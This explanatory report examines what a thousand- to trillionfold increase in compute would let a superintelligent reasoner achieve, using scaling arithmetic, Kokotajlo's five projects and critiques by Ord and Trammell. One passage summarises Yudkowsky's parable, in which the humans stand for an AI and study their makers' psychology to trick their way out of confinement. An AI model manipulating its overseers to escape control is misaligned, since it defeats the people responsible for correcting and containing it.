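# What Vastly More Compute Would Let a Superintelligent Reasoner Do

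## Compute, and the ways a reasoner can spend it

Scientists and mathematicians know many methods that they rarely use because the calculations would take too long. Examples include checking every case, simulating a large piece of material atom by atom, and working on one problem for the equivalent of centuries. An AI far more capable than any human could use some of those methods if it had a thousand, a million or a trillion times today's computing power. People who study advanced AI disagree about which ones, and about how much discovery would follow. They disagree partly because nobody has some of the relevant facts yet, and partly because they treat different kinds of resource use, or different kinds of gain, as the same. Fairly simple arithmetic can clear up that second problem.

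Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover chips, software and data centres, but only the narrow sense can be expressed as a single number. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The supercomputer Frontier averaged 1.1 billion billion of these per second in its record run of May 2022. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*, if all 8 billion people on Earth each did one calculation per second, they would need four years to do what Frontier does in one second.

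The largest AI training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. At its record speed, Frontier would take about three years to perform that many operations, and the 8 billion people would take about 400 million years.

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so "6 OOMs" in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* means a factor of a million, and 12 OOMs is a factor of a trillion. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) imagined a "Compute Fairy" who made every computer a trillion times faster in 2016. Developers who really used about 10²³ FLOP on a system would then have used 10³⁵, which would take the Frontier supercomputer nearly three billion years.

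Developers spend training compute once, to produce a model, and inference compute each time the finished model works on a problem. Researchers usually measure inference compute by the amount of text a model generates or the number of reasoning paths it explores, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The unit of text is the token, about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* notes that the hidden tokens a reasoning model generates before its visible answer also count as output, so a one-line reply can follow a very long calculation. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, receiving the result of each action before it continues.

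A superintelligent reasoner is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at reasoning in every field. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The United States government now uses the phrase more broadly. Under an order that the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 29 September 2026, federal agencies write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that a proposed legal definition is still to come.

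### Five ways to spend it

Two problems can take the same number of operations and still differ enormously in how much extra processors help. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of steps. Extra processors greatly speed up a stack of easy puzzles but do very little for one hard puzzle. A problem's serial depth is the number of steps that must come one after another, however many processors are available.

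The most obvious way to use extra inference compute is to extend a single line of thought. This process is serial because each step builds on the text before it. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that its main weakness is that an early mistake has to be noticed and repaired within the same line, since there is no other line to fall back on.

Many independent attempts, by contrast, can run fully in parallel, and each takes no longer than before. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a one-in-a-million chance, a million attempts give about 63% and ten million give more than 99.99%. If p is zero, no number of attempts helps. Finding the right answer among the attempts also requires a verifier, which is any procedure that tells right answers from wrong ones, such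 as a proof checker or a laboratory measurement. A verifier that wrongly passes one bad answer in a thousand will pass about a thousand bad answers in a million attempts, perhaps alongside a single good one.

Cooperating agents fall in between. They can divide a problem and exchange results, so much of the work happens at once, but an agent that needs a lemma from another agent has to wait for it. Ramez Naam, a futurist sceptical of the larger claims for agent swarms, cites an OpenAI run in which around 10,000 agents worked concurrently for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. He points out that the number of agents doesn't show how much each additional one contributed.

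Systematic search explores a tree of partial solutions, scores the branches and puts more effort into the promising ones. A machine can examine many branches in parallel, but it must score and choose in successive rounds. Search can take far less compute than blind attempts, but Hariri and colleagues note that once a search has cut every branch leading to the correct answer, no later computation can recover it. Cutting a branch is safe only when a check proves that nothing below it can work, and learned scoring models generally don't provide such proof.

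Simulation means calculating how a system such as a protein, a star or an economy will behave. Engineers can split the system in space and calculate the parts simultaneously. The team that built the Frontier supercomputer estimated that it had to break problems into a billion simultaneous pieces to reach its target speed. Splitting a simulation in time is harder, because each state depends on the one before it. Many simulations with different starting conditions can run at once, but a simulation of a thousand years still has to go through the years in order.

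Liu and colleagues formalise the question of how much serial depth real problems have. Roughly, a problem counts as parallel if a circuit can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size, and a width that grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so an input of a million items might need 20 layers, or 20 squared, which is 400, but not a million. They hypothesise that predicting the motion of many interacting bodies and answering mathematical questions both fall outside this class. One argument is that colliding billiard balls can simulate any computer, so a general shortcut for predicting the balls would be a shortcut for all computation. The hypothesis rests on a widely believed but unproven assumption in complexity theory, and it concerns the worst case. They acknowledge that most instances that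 come up in practice might have a parallel solution, or a good enough parallel approximation.

Even a little serial work limits the speed-up from adding machines. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from N machines as 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N), where s is the share of the work that must happen in order. If s is 1%, a thousand machines finish the job about 91 times faster than one machine, and a trillion finish it just under 100 times faster. "A trillion times more compute" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean faster computers or more of them. Kokotajlo's fairy makes each computer faster, which shortens serial and parallel work alike. A trillion times as many ordinary computers would provide the same total FLOP but leave long chains of serial steps about as slow as they are now.

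### How far a given multiple goes

If serial depth is no obstacle, the value of extra compute depends on how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem, such as the number of atoms in a molecule or yes-or-no choices in a design. A machine ten times faster finishes the same job in a tenth of the time, whatever the method. But as OpenDSA's *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?* notes, people who get a faster computer tend to run a bigger problem on it, and how much bigger that problem can be varies greatly between methods.

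When a reasoner's compute is multiplied by F, the size n of the largest problem it can solve increases. If the compute required is proportional to nᵏ, n is multiplied by F^(1/k). If it is proportional to 2ⁿ, n increases by log₂F. Constant factors cancel out in both cases.

| Cost of a problem of size n | 10³ times the compute | 10⁶ times | 10¹² times |
|---|---|---|---|
| n (linear) | 1,000 times larger | 1 million times larger | 1 trillion times larger |
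| n² | 32 times larger | 1,000 times larger | 1 million times larger |
| n³ | 10 times larger | 100 times larger | 10,000 times larger |
| n⁷ | 2.7 times larger | 7 times larger | 52 times larger |
| 2ⁿ (exponential) | 10 units larger | 20 units larger | 40 units larger |

A simulation of a cube of air illustrates the n³ row. With 100 cells along each edge, it has 100³, or a million, cells to update at every step. A thousand times the compute lets it update a billion cells, or 1,000 along each edge, which is ten times as many as before. A million times the compute allows 10¹² cells, or 10,000 along each edge, a hundredfold gain. A trillion times allows 10¹⁸ cells, or a million along each edge, which is the 10,000-fold gain in the last column. In practice, a finer grid usually needs shorter time steps too, which pushes the compute required towards n⁴ and cuts the last gain to 1,000-fold.

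The entry in the exponential row is added to the problem size, though it is easy to misread as a multiplier. If a problem of size n takes 10ⁿ steps, a trillion times the compute adds 12 to the size that can be solved, whether the old size was 13 or 13,000. A commenter in an online forum, replying to Kokotajlo's question, made a similar table for a trillionfold increase but read the exponential entry as a multiplier. They concluded that brute-force problems would go about ten times better, so a ten-year simulation would take one year. The running time was also wrong, because a machine a trillion times faster would finish that simulation in about a third of a millisecond.

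University of Victoria's *Understanding Time Complexity* reproduces a table from Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook *Computers and Intractability*, in which a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, at a microsecond each, needs 366 centuries for a problem of size 60. A machine a trillion times faster would solve it in a little over a second, but would need about 400 centuries for a problem of size 100. The extra speed makes problems between those sizes possible to solve, or at least closer to it, while problems well beyond that range remain hopeless.

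A better algorithm can move a problem to a different row, which can help more than extra hardware. In OpenDSA's example, replacing an n² method with one that takes n log n steps cuts the work on 1,024 items from about a million steps to about ten thousand. On a million items, it would cut the work around 50,000-fold. A superintelligent reasoner should be good at inventing better methods, but it can't count on finding one, because researchers suspect, without proof, that many problems have no fast general method.

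### What comes back

How fast a problem's compute requirement grows with its size determines how large a problem a reasoner can solve. Returns are a separate measure of how much more of the desired output, such as correct answers or new theories, each increase in compute produces. Naam ranks returns by level, and the levels differ greatly once compute has grown a trillionfold.

With linear returns, twice the compute gives twice the output. Unrelated jobs can scale this way, so a trillion times the compute is enough to read a trillion times as many X-ray images. With power-law returns, output grows as compute raised to some exponent a, and returns diminish when a is below 1. Doubling the output then takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, which is 4 times when a is 0.5 and 1,024 times when a is 0.1. At 0.1, a trillion times the compute yields only about 16 times the output. When the input is a number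 of workers, N workers make N^λ times the progress of one, where λ is the parallelization exponent. A λ of 1 means that no effort is lost by working in parallel. At 0.5, a million workers make as much progress as a thousand would if λ were 1.

Logarithmic returns are weaker still. Each tenfold increase in compute gives the same gain, so a trillion times the compute gives twelve of those gains. Independent attempts by AI agents follow this pattern by construction on the rating scale in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026). Even weaker returns shrink with each tenfold increase. Some of these curves keep rising slowly, while others saturate, or level off at a ceiling. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes such a ceiling on harder tasks, where the agent used extra tokens to refine a strategy it had already chosen.

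If the value of a result is proportional to the size n of the problem solved, returns to compute follow a power law with exponent 0.5 when the compute required grows as n², and are logarithmic when it grows as 2ⁿ. But value is often far from proportional to size. If a useful drug design requires settling 130 yes-or-no choices together, a search that can handle 100 is worthless and one that can handle 140 is very valuable, though both sit on the same logarithmic curve. More compute can also add nothing, as when a simulation with ten times finer detail gives the same answer as the coarse one. You can't tell from a curve fitted to average scores which of these cases applies to a particular scientific problem.

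Some people expect far more compute to bring far more discovery, arguing that a sufficiently able reasoner would keep finding productive ways to use it, including developing better algorithms. Others expect returns to diminish too fast for that, arguing that most research involves problems where even a trillionfold increase in compute brings modest gains. A third group argues that discovery is limited mainly by evidence about the world, which instruments and experiments take time to produce.

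## The case that far more compute would bring far more discovery

People who expect far more compute to bring far more discovery usually start by arguing that scientists already have data that would support much better theories, but that working those theories out takes more thinking than humans can do. If they are right, a superintelligent reasoner with enough compute could make a lot of progress with existing measurements and would need fewer new ones. They also argue that a computer could do a human lifetime's thinking in a few days, and that a trillion times more compute would make possible searches that nobody attempts now.

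### What a small amount of data can reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, made the claim about evidence in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers record the changes as a string of bits, and almost everyone tries to work out what it means.

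The civilization finds structure within hours. The string falls into groups of 32 bits, and the second group differs from the first in only 7 places. After 16,384 bits, or 512 groups, the string starts to repeat approximately, which suggests a grid 512 cells wide. The stars stop after about a month and a half. By then the civilization has 256 rows of 512 cells, with 32 bits in each cell. The total is 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photograph.

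The grid looks like a picture, except that cells side by side resemble each other more than cells one above the other. After years of work, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three dimensions behave differently from the other two. The other treats it as a cellular automaton, a grid that updates itself by a simple rule. Researchers guard against theories that merely fit the data they were built on by showing gifted students only the first 32 rows and checking how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

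Ten years later the stars flicker again and send a second grid. Its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the automaton theory, because the new grid looks nothing like the next step of any proposed rule. It does fit objects moving slightly in the five-dimensional space, so physicists start looking for the laws of their motion. The third grid, ten years after that, shows how the speeds change, which forces a major revision. The fourth adds little. The fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

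Yudkowsky's moral is that humans, Einstein included, make very poor use of the data they have. Applying this to our own universe, he writes that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's mechanics would compete with it. Critics have attacked this claim on the physics, but it is about which theories a reasoner would think of, which is weaker than a claim about working out which one is true. Bernhard Riemann's work in mathematics had already produced the curved geometry that Einstein's theory of gravity needed. Yudkowsky thinks that mathematicians in a very different universe would likewise have come up with projections from three dimensions to two, even if they had never seen one.

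He accepts that data have a limit. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose every candidate theory makes a firm prediction about the next bit, and the theories that predict a 1 hold a share q of the probability. The reasoner expects a 1 with probability q, which would eliminate 1 − q, and a 0 with probability 1 − q, which would eliminate q. The expected amount eliminated is 2q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of one half when q is one half. A bit that the reasoner could mostly have predicted eliminates less on average, and a bit unrelated to the question eliminates nothing.

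But each ideal bit halves the number of equally likely theories, so twenty bits narrow a million theories down to one, and thirty do the same for a billion. Even if 99% of the first grid were redundant, about 42,000 useful bits would remain. In principle, that is enough to single out one theory from all those that fit in about two pages of plain text, and the equations of general relativity take up far less space.

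A reasoner that uses each bit less well needs more bits. A commenter on the story imagined one reasoner who eliminates half the remaining hypotheses with each bit and another who eliminates only a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the first needs 30 bits and the second about 72. With better thinking, the second reasoner would need fewer than half as many observations, and the whole view depends on thinking being able to replace observations in this way.

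It is much less clear how much of that trade a finite computer could make. The theoretical limit is Solomonoff induction, which tests every computable theory against the data, gives more weight to simpler ones, and needs infinite computing power. Yudkowsky makes a good case that humans are far from this ideal, but he doesn't estimate how much of the gap a thousand or a trillion times more compute would close. He would even bet, at modest odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its data efficiently, though he doesn't trust himself to set limits on one. The physicists in his story succeed because he gave them a signal with a simple explanation.

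Another commenter objected that the civilization has more than four million bits to work from, because its scientists grew up surrounded by objects, light and motion, and that experience shaped their minds. This is a fair point about the story, but it weakens the wider view less, because a superintelligent reasoner wouldn't start from nothing either and could begin with everything humans have published.

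### Ten years of thought in nine hours

The story is a parable in which the humans represent the AI and the aliens represent its makers. The humans live through half a billion years in what the aliens experience as the first three days of talking, which makes the humans about 60 billion times faster. The humans use the time to study the aliens' psychology and trick their way out of confinement, but they still rely on the aliens' physics papers, and on alien laboratories to make the first components of their machines.

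Nobody offers 60 billion as a forecast, but Yudkowsky has since defended a smaller number on physical grounds. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors with neurons. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons spike about a hundred times a second. At one billion switches a second, a transistor can switch 10 million times between two spikes. The supplement assumes that doing the work of one spike takes 1,000 sequential switches, so a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

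At 10,000 times human speed, ten years of thought (about 87,700 hours) would take about 8.8 hours. The seventy years that the humans in the story spend on their grids would take about two and a half days.

The allowance of 1,000 switches measures serial depth, the number of switches that happen one after another, rather than the total number of transistors. Hundreds of transistors might hold the state of one neuron, and the supplement allows them to change a thousand times in a row, as if each point along the spike's path altered the next. The allowance leaves out the calculation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire, because scientists don't agree on what that would take. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if the shortest possible chain for that calculation needed well over a thousand switches, given how parallel biology tends to be, but they have no measurement to support this.

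They also assume that engineers could build much of the circuitry into the hardware. They acknowledge that the simplest version, with fixed rules for which neurons fire next, couldn't learn and probably wouldn't reproduce what a brain does. So the 10,000 figure describes what existing transistors allow in principle, once somebody knows how to arrange them, rather than how fast any existing AI thinks.

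If the estimate of a 10,000-fold speedup is roughly right, it would help with serial work, where adding machines does little. A proof in which every step depends on the last would get the full speedup. But only thinking would be faster, so the reasoner would experience a one-day wait for a laboratory result as 27 years.

### Five projects for a trillion times the compute

The civilization in the story has billions of people thinking at once, in addition to its speed. In his essay on the Compute Fairy, Kokotajlo quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a human brain. At that rate, seven billion people thinking for ten years would perform roughly 2 × 10³³ FLOP. The 10³⁵ FLOP that his fairy makes available for a single project would be enough for about 45 such decades, provided that someone had software as efficient as a brain.

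Kokotajlo asked what people could do with that budget using only the ideas of 2020. The fairy also multiplies memory and connection speed by a trillion, so neither is a bottleneck. He sketched five projects, but noted that he isn't an AI scientist and that experts would design better versions.

Kokotajlo called the first one OmegaStar. DeepMind had spent about 10²³ FLOP training AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. AlphaStar has about 10⁸ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about a tenth of the number of connections in a honeybee's brain. OmegaStar would be 10 million times larger, about the size of a human brain, and he expected it to need at most 10³⁰ FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft. He would then give it the same amount of practice on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam online store. He put the total at 10³⁴ FLOP, though his figures multiply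 to 3 × 10³⁴. Even the higher total leaves most of the budget for predicting text, images and video.

Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model of 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on 10¹⁷ pieces of the world's text, audio and video. At six operations per parameter per piece of data, training takes 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Developers would then arrange calls to the model into a kind of bureaucracy, in which some calls break a task into parts, others do the parts and others combine the results. They would run 50,000 different bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, keep and vary the best, and repeat for 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo calculated that this would take 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

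A commenter pointed out two problems with that last sum, and Kokotajlo thanked them for catching the error. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter per token, not six, so the search needs only a third as much compute. But the sum also assumes that each call handles a single token. If each call handled a thousand tokens, the length of a short document, the full 10³⁵ operations would be enough for 100 generations instead of 50,000.

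Kokotajlo's Crystal Nights project would rerun evolution in a virtual world until something intelligent appeared. Cotra had estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of animal life performed about 10²⁵ FLOP every second for a billion years, or more than 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. The budget of 10³⁵ FLOP is too small by a factor of about a million. Kokotajlo hoped to make up the difference by starting with large-brained land animals, reducing the food big brains need, raising the mutation rate and rewarding intelligence directly, much as dog breeders get faster results than wild selection. He could roughly estimate the saving from only the first of these changes, at one or two orders of magnitude. He also cites an older estimate by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that ranges from 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ FLOP. At the top of that range, the budget is too small by a factor of 10¹⁶.

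Neuromorph would start from a brain scan. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard model of the neuron, requires 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron, so simulating a whole brain would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 10²⁵ FLOP for a simulated year, rounding up. Since scans miss many details, the project would fill them in at random, run the brain for a simulated year, check whether it learned anything, and adjust. Running 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations would take 10³⁵ FLOP in total.

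The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to Neuromorph using the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 worm brains for a day each, over 100 generations, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost around $3, yet as far as he knew nobody had produced a working worm this way. Kokotajlo replied that the worm's genes may specify each of its few neurons individually, which would make a worm harder to copy per neuron than a human. Shah answered that even if the worm were a hundred times harder, the cost would be only $300. He expected the real obstacle to be a long list of unspecified details, such as how to connect the neurons, and thought a search over all of them would quickly exhaust the budget. Kokotajlo considered Neuromorph the least likely of the five to work, though still more likely than not. The worm seems to me the best evidence in the exchange, because the compute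 was already nearly free and apparently nobody had made the method work.

### Skunkworks

The projects described so far would all use compute to create an AI. Skunkworks would use it for engineering, so it comes closest to what a superintelligent reasoner might do with a large compute budget.

Kokotajlo modeled it on an antenna that flew on NASA's ST5 mission. Engineers had a program generate antenna designs, simulate how each would perform, alter the better ones and repeat. A pair of conventional antennas designed by a contractor achieved 38% efficiency. Replacing one with an evolved antenna raised this to 80%, and replacing both raised it to 93%. The evolved design also had fewer parts and took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one.

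Skunkworks would do the same for something like a rocket engine. It would simulate 1,000 variants of a design in each generation for 1,000 generations, or a million simulations in all. Each simulation would use a million times more compute than today's, so together they would use exactly the trillionfold increase.

The compute needed for a three-dimensional simulation grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of cells along each side, so a million times more compute makes the cells only about 32 times smaller in each direction. An engineer who now divides a combustion chamber into one-centimetre cells could use cells of about a third of a millimetre. That could be a large improvement if the important swirls in the flow are a millimetre across, but no help if they are far smaller.

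The search would also gain more from faster computers than from more of them, because some of its steps must run in order. With computers a trillion times faster, the entire search would finish in the time one simulation takes now. With a trillion times as many computers at today's speed, the 1,000 variants could run side by side, but the 1,000 generations would still have to run one after another, and each simulation would have about 32 times as many time steps as it does now. If one simulation now takes an hour, the search would take at least three and a half years.

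A million designs is also only enough to try every combination of 20 yes-or-no choices, and a rocket engine involves far more. The method depends on partial improvements that lead towards better designs, so that the search can ignore nearly all the possibilities. Antennas suited it well because their physics is thoroughly understood, so a design that did well in the simulation had a good chance of doing well in space.

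An aerospace engineer commented on the essay that many problems are limited by a lack of good experimental data. The engineer's example was how liquid propellant sloshes in a tank in zero gravity, where a finer calculation can't replace measurements that nobody has made. Kokotajlo largely agreed. He replied that existing simulations are accurate enough to be useful, so far better ones should be more useful, but he didn't know whether they would be useful enough to transform anything. In the essay, he had suggested that Skunkworks might help people design nanomachines, or help small states build weapons of mass destruction, but he wasn't sure it would be a big deal.

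### His odds, and what has happened since

Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that his scenario would produce "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His reasoning suggested 99%, but he lowered the number out of caution. Cotra's forecast implied about 50%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave 65% for the same scenario and 25% for a millionfold increase in compute.

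These are odds on whether people could build a powerful AI, which this report assumes. They are little help in estimating how many discoveries the AI would then make. Kokotajlo also conceded, in reply to a reviewer, that he had mostly described how the systems would be trained and left readers to work out what the systems would achieve.

After talking to people who disagreed, he listed reasons a trillion times more compute might not be enough. He gave about a 20% chance that scaling laws, the regular curves that relate a model's performance to its compute, would level off within the next millionfold increase in compute. That would probably make Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar fail, but he thought it wouldn't affect the other three. He gave about a 10% chance that long tasks would need an infeasible amount of training compute, since a model that must work for weeks before getting feedback on whether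 it succeeded learns very little per FLOP. He gave another 5% to unknown problems and mentioned data shortages there, although he expected those to cause only a couple of years' delay. Some people had told him to cut his estimate to 50% because everything turns out harder than it looks. He declined and settled on 80%, more confident than before that he was basically right.

Five years later, the first two worries look weaker, at least over the range of compute that developers have covered. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the scaling laws have mostly held, and that by early 2026 AI systems were progressing through tasks that take people hours and were close to tasks that take a day. The training runs behind this progress were about a thousand times larger than those of 2020, so a trillionfold increase is still a very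 long extrapolation.

The 2021 essay's premise has dated more than its conclusion. It held ideas fixed at their 2020 level and let compute grow, but ideas also improved quickly. Alexander cites John Crox, who compared Cotra's forecast and a later one by Tom Davidson with data from the research group Epoch. Both forecasts had effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, growing 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and better algorithms made each operation about three times as effective each year. A trillionfold increase takes a little under 12 years at 10.7-fold a year and nearly 22 at 3.6-fold. Since 2024, developers have also found that they can improve results with more inference compute. The 2021 essay used most of its compute to produce AI systems, so it barely covers this.

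Proponents answer doubts about whether the hardware will arrive by pointing to better algorithms. A superintelligent reasoner could improve the methods by which AI learns, and so get more from the chips it already has. Redwood Research's median estimate is a gain of about six orders of magnitude in effective compute in the first year after AI takes over all the research inside an AI company. Nobody has observed such a year, so the estimate rests on reasoning about how much faster the research would go. It also measures progress in making AI models. A better way to train a language model doesn't reduce the compute that a fluid simulation needs, so a millionfold gain in effective compute is not a millionfold gain for Skunkworks.

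Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* extends the same reply to data. Today's AI systems might need millions of recorded examples to learn each job in the economy, and collecting those could take years or decades. Forethought expects AI to become superhuman first at AI research, which can be done inside a data centre, and then to invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. People could then collect the data in a few months. Human workers show that such learning is possible for the jobs they already do, but not how much data it would take to find a theory that no human has found.

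## The case that returns to compute diminish too fast

People who expect diminishing returns mostly agree that more compute will keep helping. But they argue that each gain takes so many times more compute than the last that even a trillionfold increase would produce only a few.

### What it costs to halve the error

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, made this argument about training compute in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He examined graphs that OpenAI published in 2020, which AI companies often cite as evidence that scaling works. On the first graph, reducing the error from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute.

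OpenAI's formula gives the same answer. The error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. If the formula held indefinitely, a thousand times the compute would divide the error by 1.4, and a trillion times would divide it by 4. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a second halving would take another factor of a million, and that by the third "probably it's game over".

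The "error" here is the test loss. Researchers run the model on text it didn't train on and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. If that probability is p, the loss for the token is −ln(p), and the test loss is the average over all the tokens. A model that can only guess evenly among about 400 tokens has a loss of 6, and one that has narrowed them down to 20 has a loss of 3. Halving the loss again, to 1.5, would narrow them down to four or five, and halving it once more would leave about two. Most sentences could sensibly continue in several ways, so the loss can't reach zero, and that last halving may be impossible with any amount of compute.

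Halving the loss also takes about 2,000 times as much data when data is the scarce input. A later study, known as Chinchilla, found that the compute needed grows even faster than OpenAI's formula predicts. Ord also doubts that better algorithms solve the problem. Even if they cut the compute needed about threefold each year, he argues, the next halving still takes a million times as much compute as the last. That's true, but a threefold reduction every year compounds to a millionfold reduction in under 13 years, which is enough for one more halving on the same hardware.

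A small change in the loss can still mean a large change in ability. By Ord's count, OpenAI used about 70 times more compute for GPT-3 than for GPT-2, and about 70 times more again for GPT-4. According to the 2020 formula, each step should have lowered the loss by only about 19%, yet Ord agrees that each brought a very noticeable improvement.

One reason is that the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. Suppose a written solution to a hard problem has 1,000 tokens, and only one of them requires the key idea. If the old model gave that token a probability of one in a thousand and a new model gives it one half, the average loss falls by about 0.006. From a loss of 3, that is a drop of 0.2%, but the new model finds the idea half the time and the old one almost never did. A model could get the same reduction by becoming slightly better at predicting commas. So we can't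 predict from the scaling law alone how many discoveries a trillion times more compute would bring.

Ord accepts much of this. He writes that real-world effects may scale far better than the loss does, and that the human mind, which learns without reading the whole internet, shows that more efficient methods are possible. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he adds that pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference each behave differently, and that nobody knows whether researchers will find new ways to scale. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility of thresholds, where a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't, though its author isn't sure they exist.

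Ord also sees diminishing returns in inference compute. He uses a chart of cost against task length from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task when people do it, but each AI agent on the chart reached a point where spending more barely lengthened the tasks it could do. The cost for people rises in proportion to task length almost by definition, because METR measures a task's length by how long people take. The agents' plateaus are better evidence, though each applies only to one model.

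### Ten thousand agents, a hundred times the progress

Running more agents at once is an alternative to making one agent think for longer. Ord estimates that the parallelization exponent, the λ in N^λ where N is the number of agents, is 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes him as calling this "very much in line" with economists' estimates for human teams. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for instance, uses 0.75 for human research.

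| Agents working at once | Progress if λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.7 | If λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 times | about 630 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 million | 1,000 times | about 16,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1 trillion | 1 million times | about 250 million times | 1 trillion times |

Suppose a project would take one agent 10,000 hours. If λ is 0.5, a group of 10,000 agents finishes it in 100 hours but uses a million agent-hours, 100 times as many as the single agent. If λ is 0.7, the group finishes in about 16 hours and uses about 160,000 agent-hours. A developer in a hurry might happily accept the extra compute use, but one with a fixed amount of compute and plenty of time would do better with fewer agents.

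The bottom row of the table assumes that λ stays the same from a few agents to a trillion, which nobody has tested. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to expect λ to fall, which it credits to the economist Phil Trammell. A growing population of researchers can do the easily divided tasks first, so each new batch is left with tasks that are harder to divide.

Even if λ holds steady, researchers have to deal with ideas becoming harder to find. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord starts from a standard equation in the economics of growth:

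rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to L^λ / A^β. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β.

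*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a β of 2.4. Suppose also that λ is 0.75, technology is improving by 1% a year, and the number of researchers suddenly rises a millionfold and stays there. Technology becomes about 16 times better in the first year, which would have taken about 280 years at the old rate. After ten years it is about 41 times better than at the start, which would have taken about 370 years at the old rate. So the first year brings about three times as much progress as the next nine combined.

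A 41-fold improvement is tiny next to a millionfold increase in researchers, but it would transform the world if it happened in a decade. The equation leaves out any time researchers would spend waiting for experiments.

### When there are more researchers than anyone can use

Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks that even the standard equation overstates how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Under that equation, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short. His paper *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to produce robots faster or more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, the factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes. The engineers have to find possible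 improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time, but somebody would have to build it first.

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools like that simulator. In his model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of the raw inputs and the amount that parallelization technology can put to use. Suppose today's tools let at most 10,000 researchers work productively on a problem. If λ is 0.5, those 10,000 make 100 times the progress of one researcher. The standard equation predicts that a million researchers would make 1,000 times the progress of one. In Trammell's model they make only 100 times as much, because 990,000 of them have nothing useful to do.

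Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. First, training runs involve steps that must run in sequence, and extra chips don't reduce the number of steps. Second, AI researchers have to coordinate. A million of them need a million distinct plans, and they need to learn from one another's results and combine their work. Software for managing teams of agents helps, but improving that software is a research problem with the same limits.

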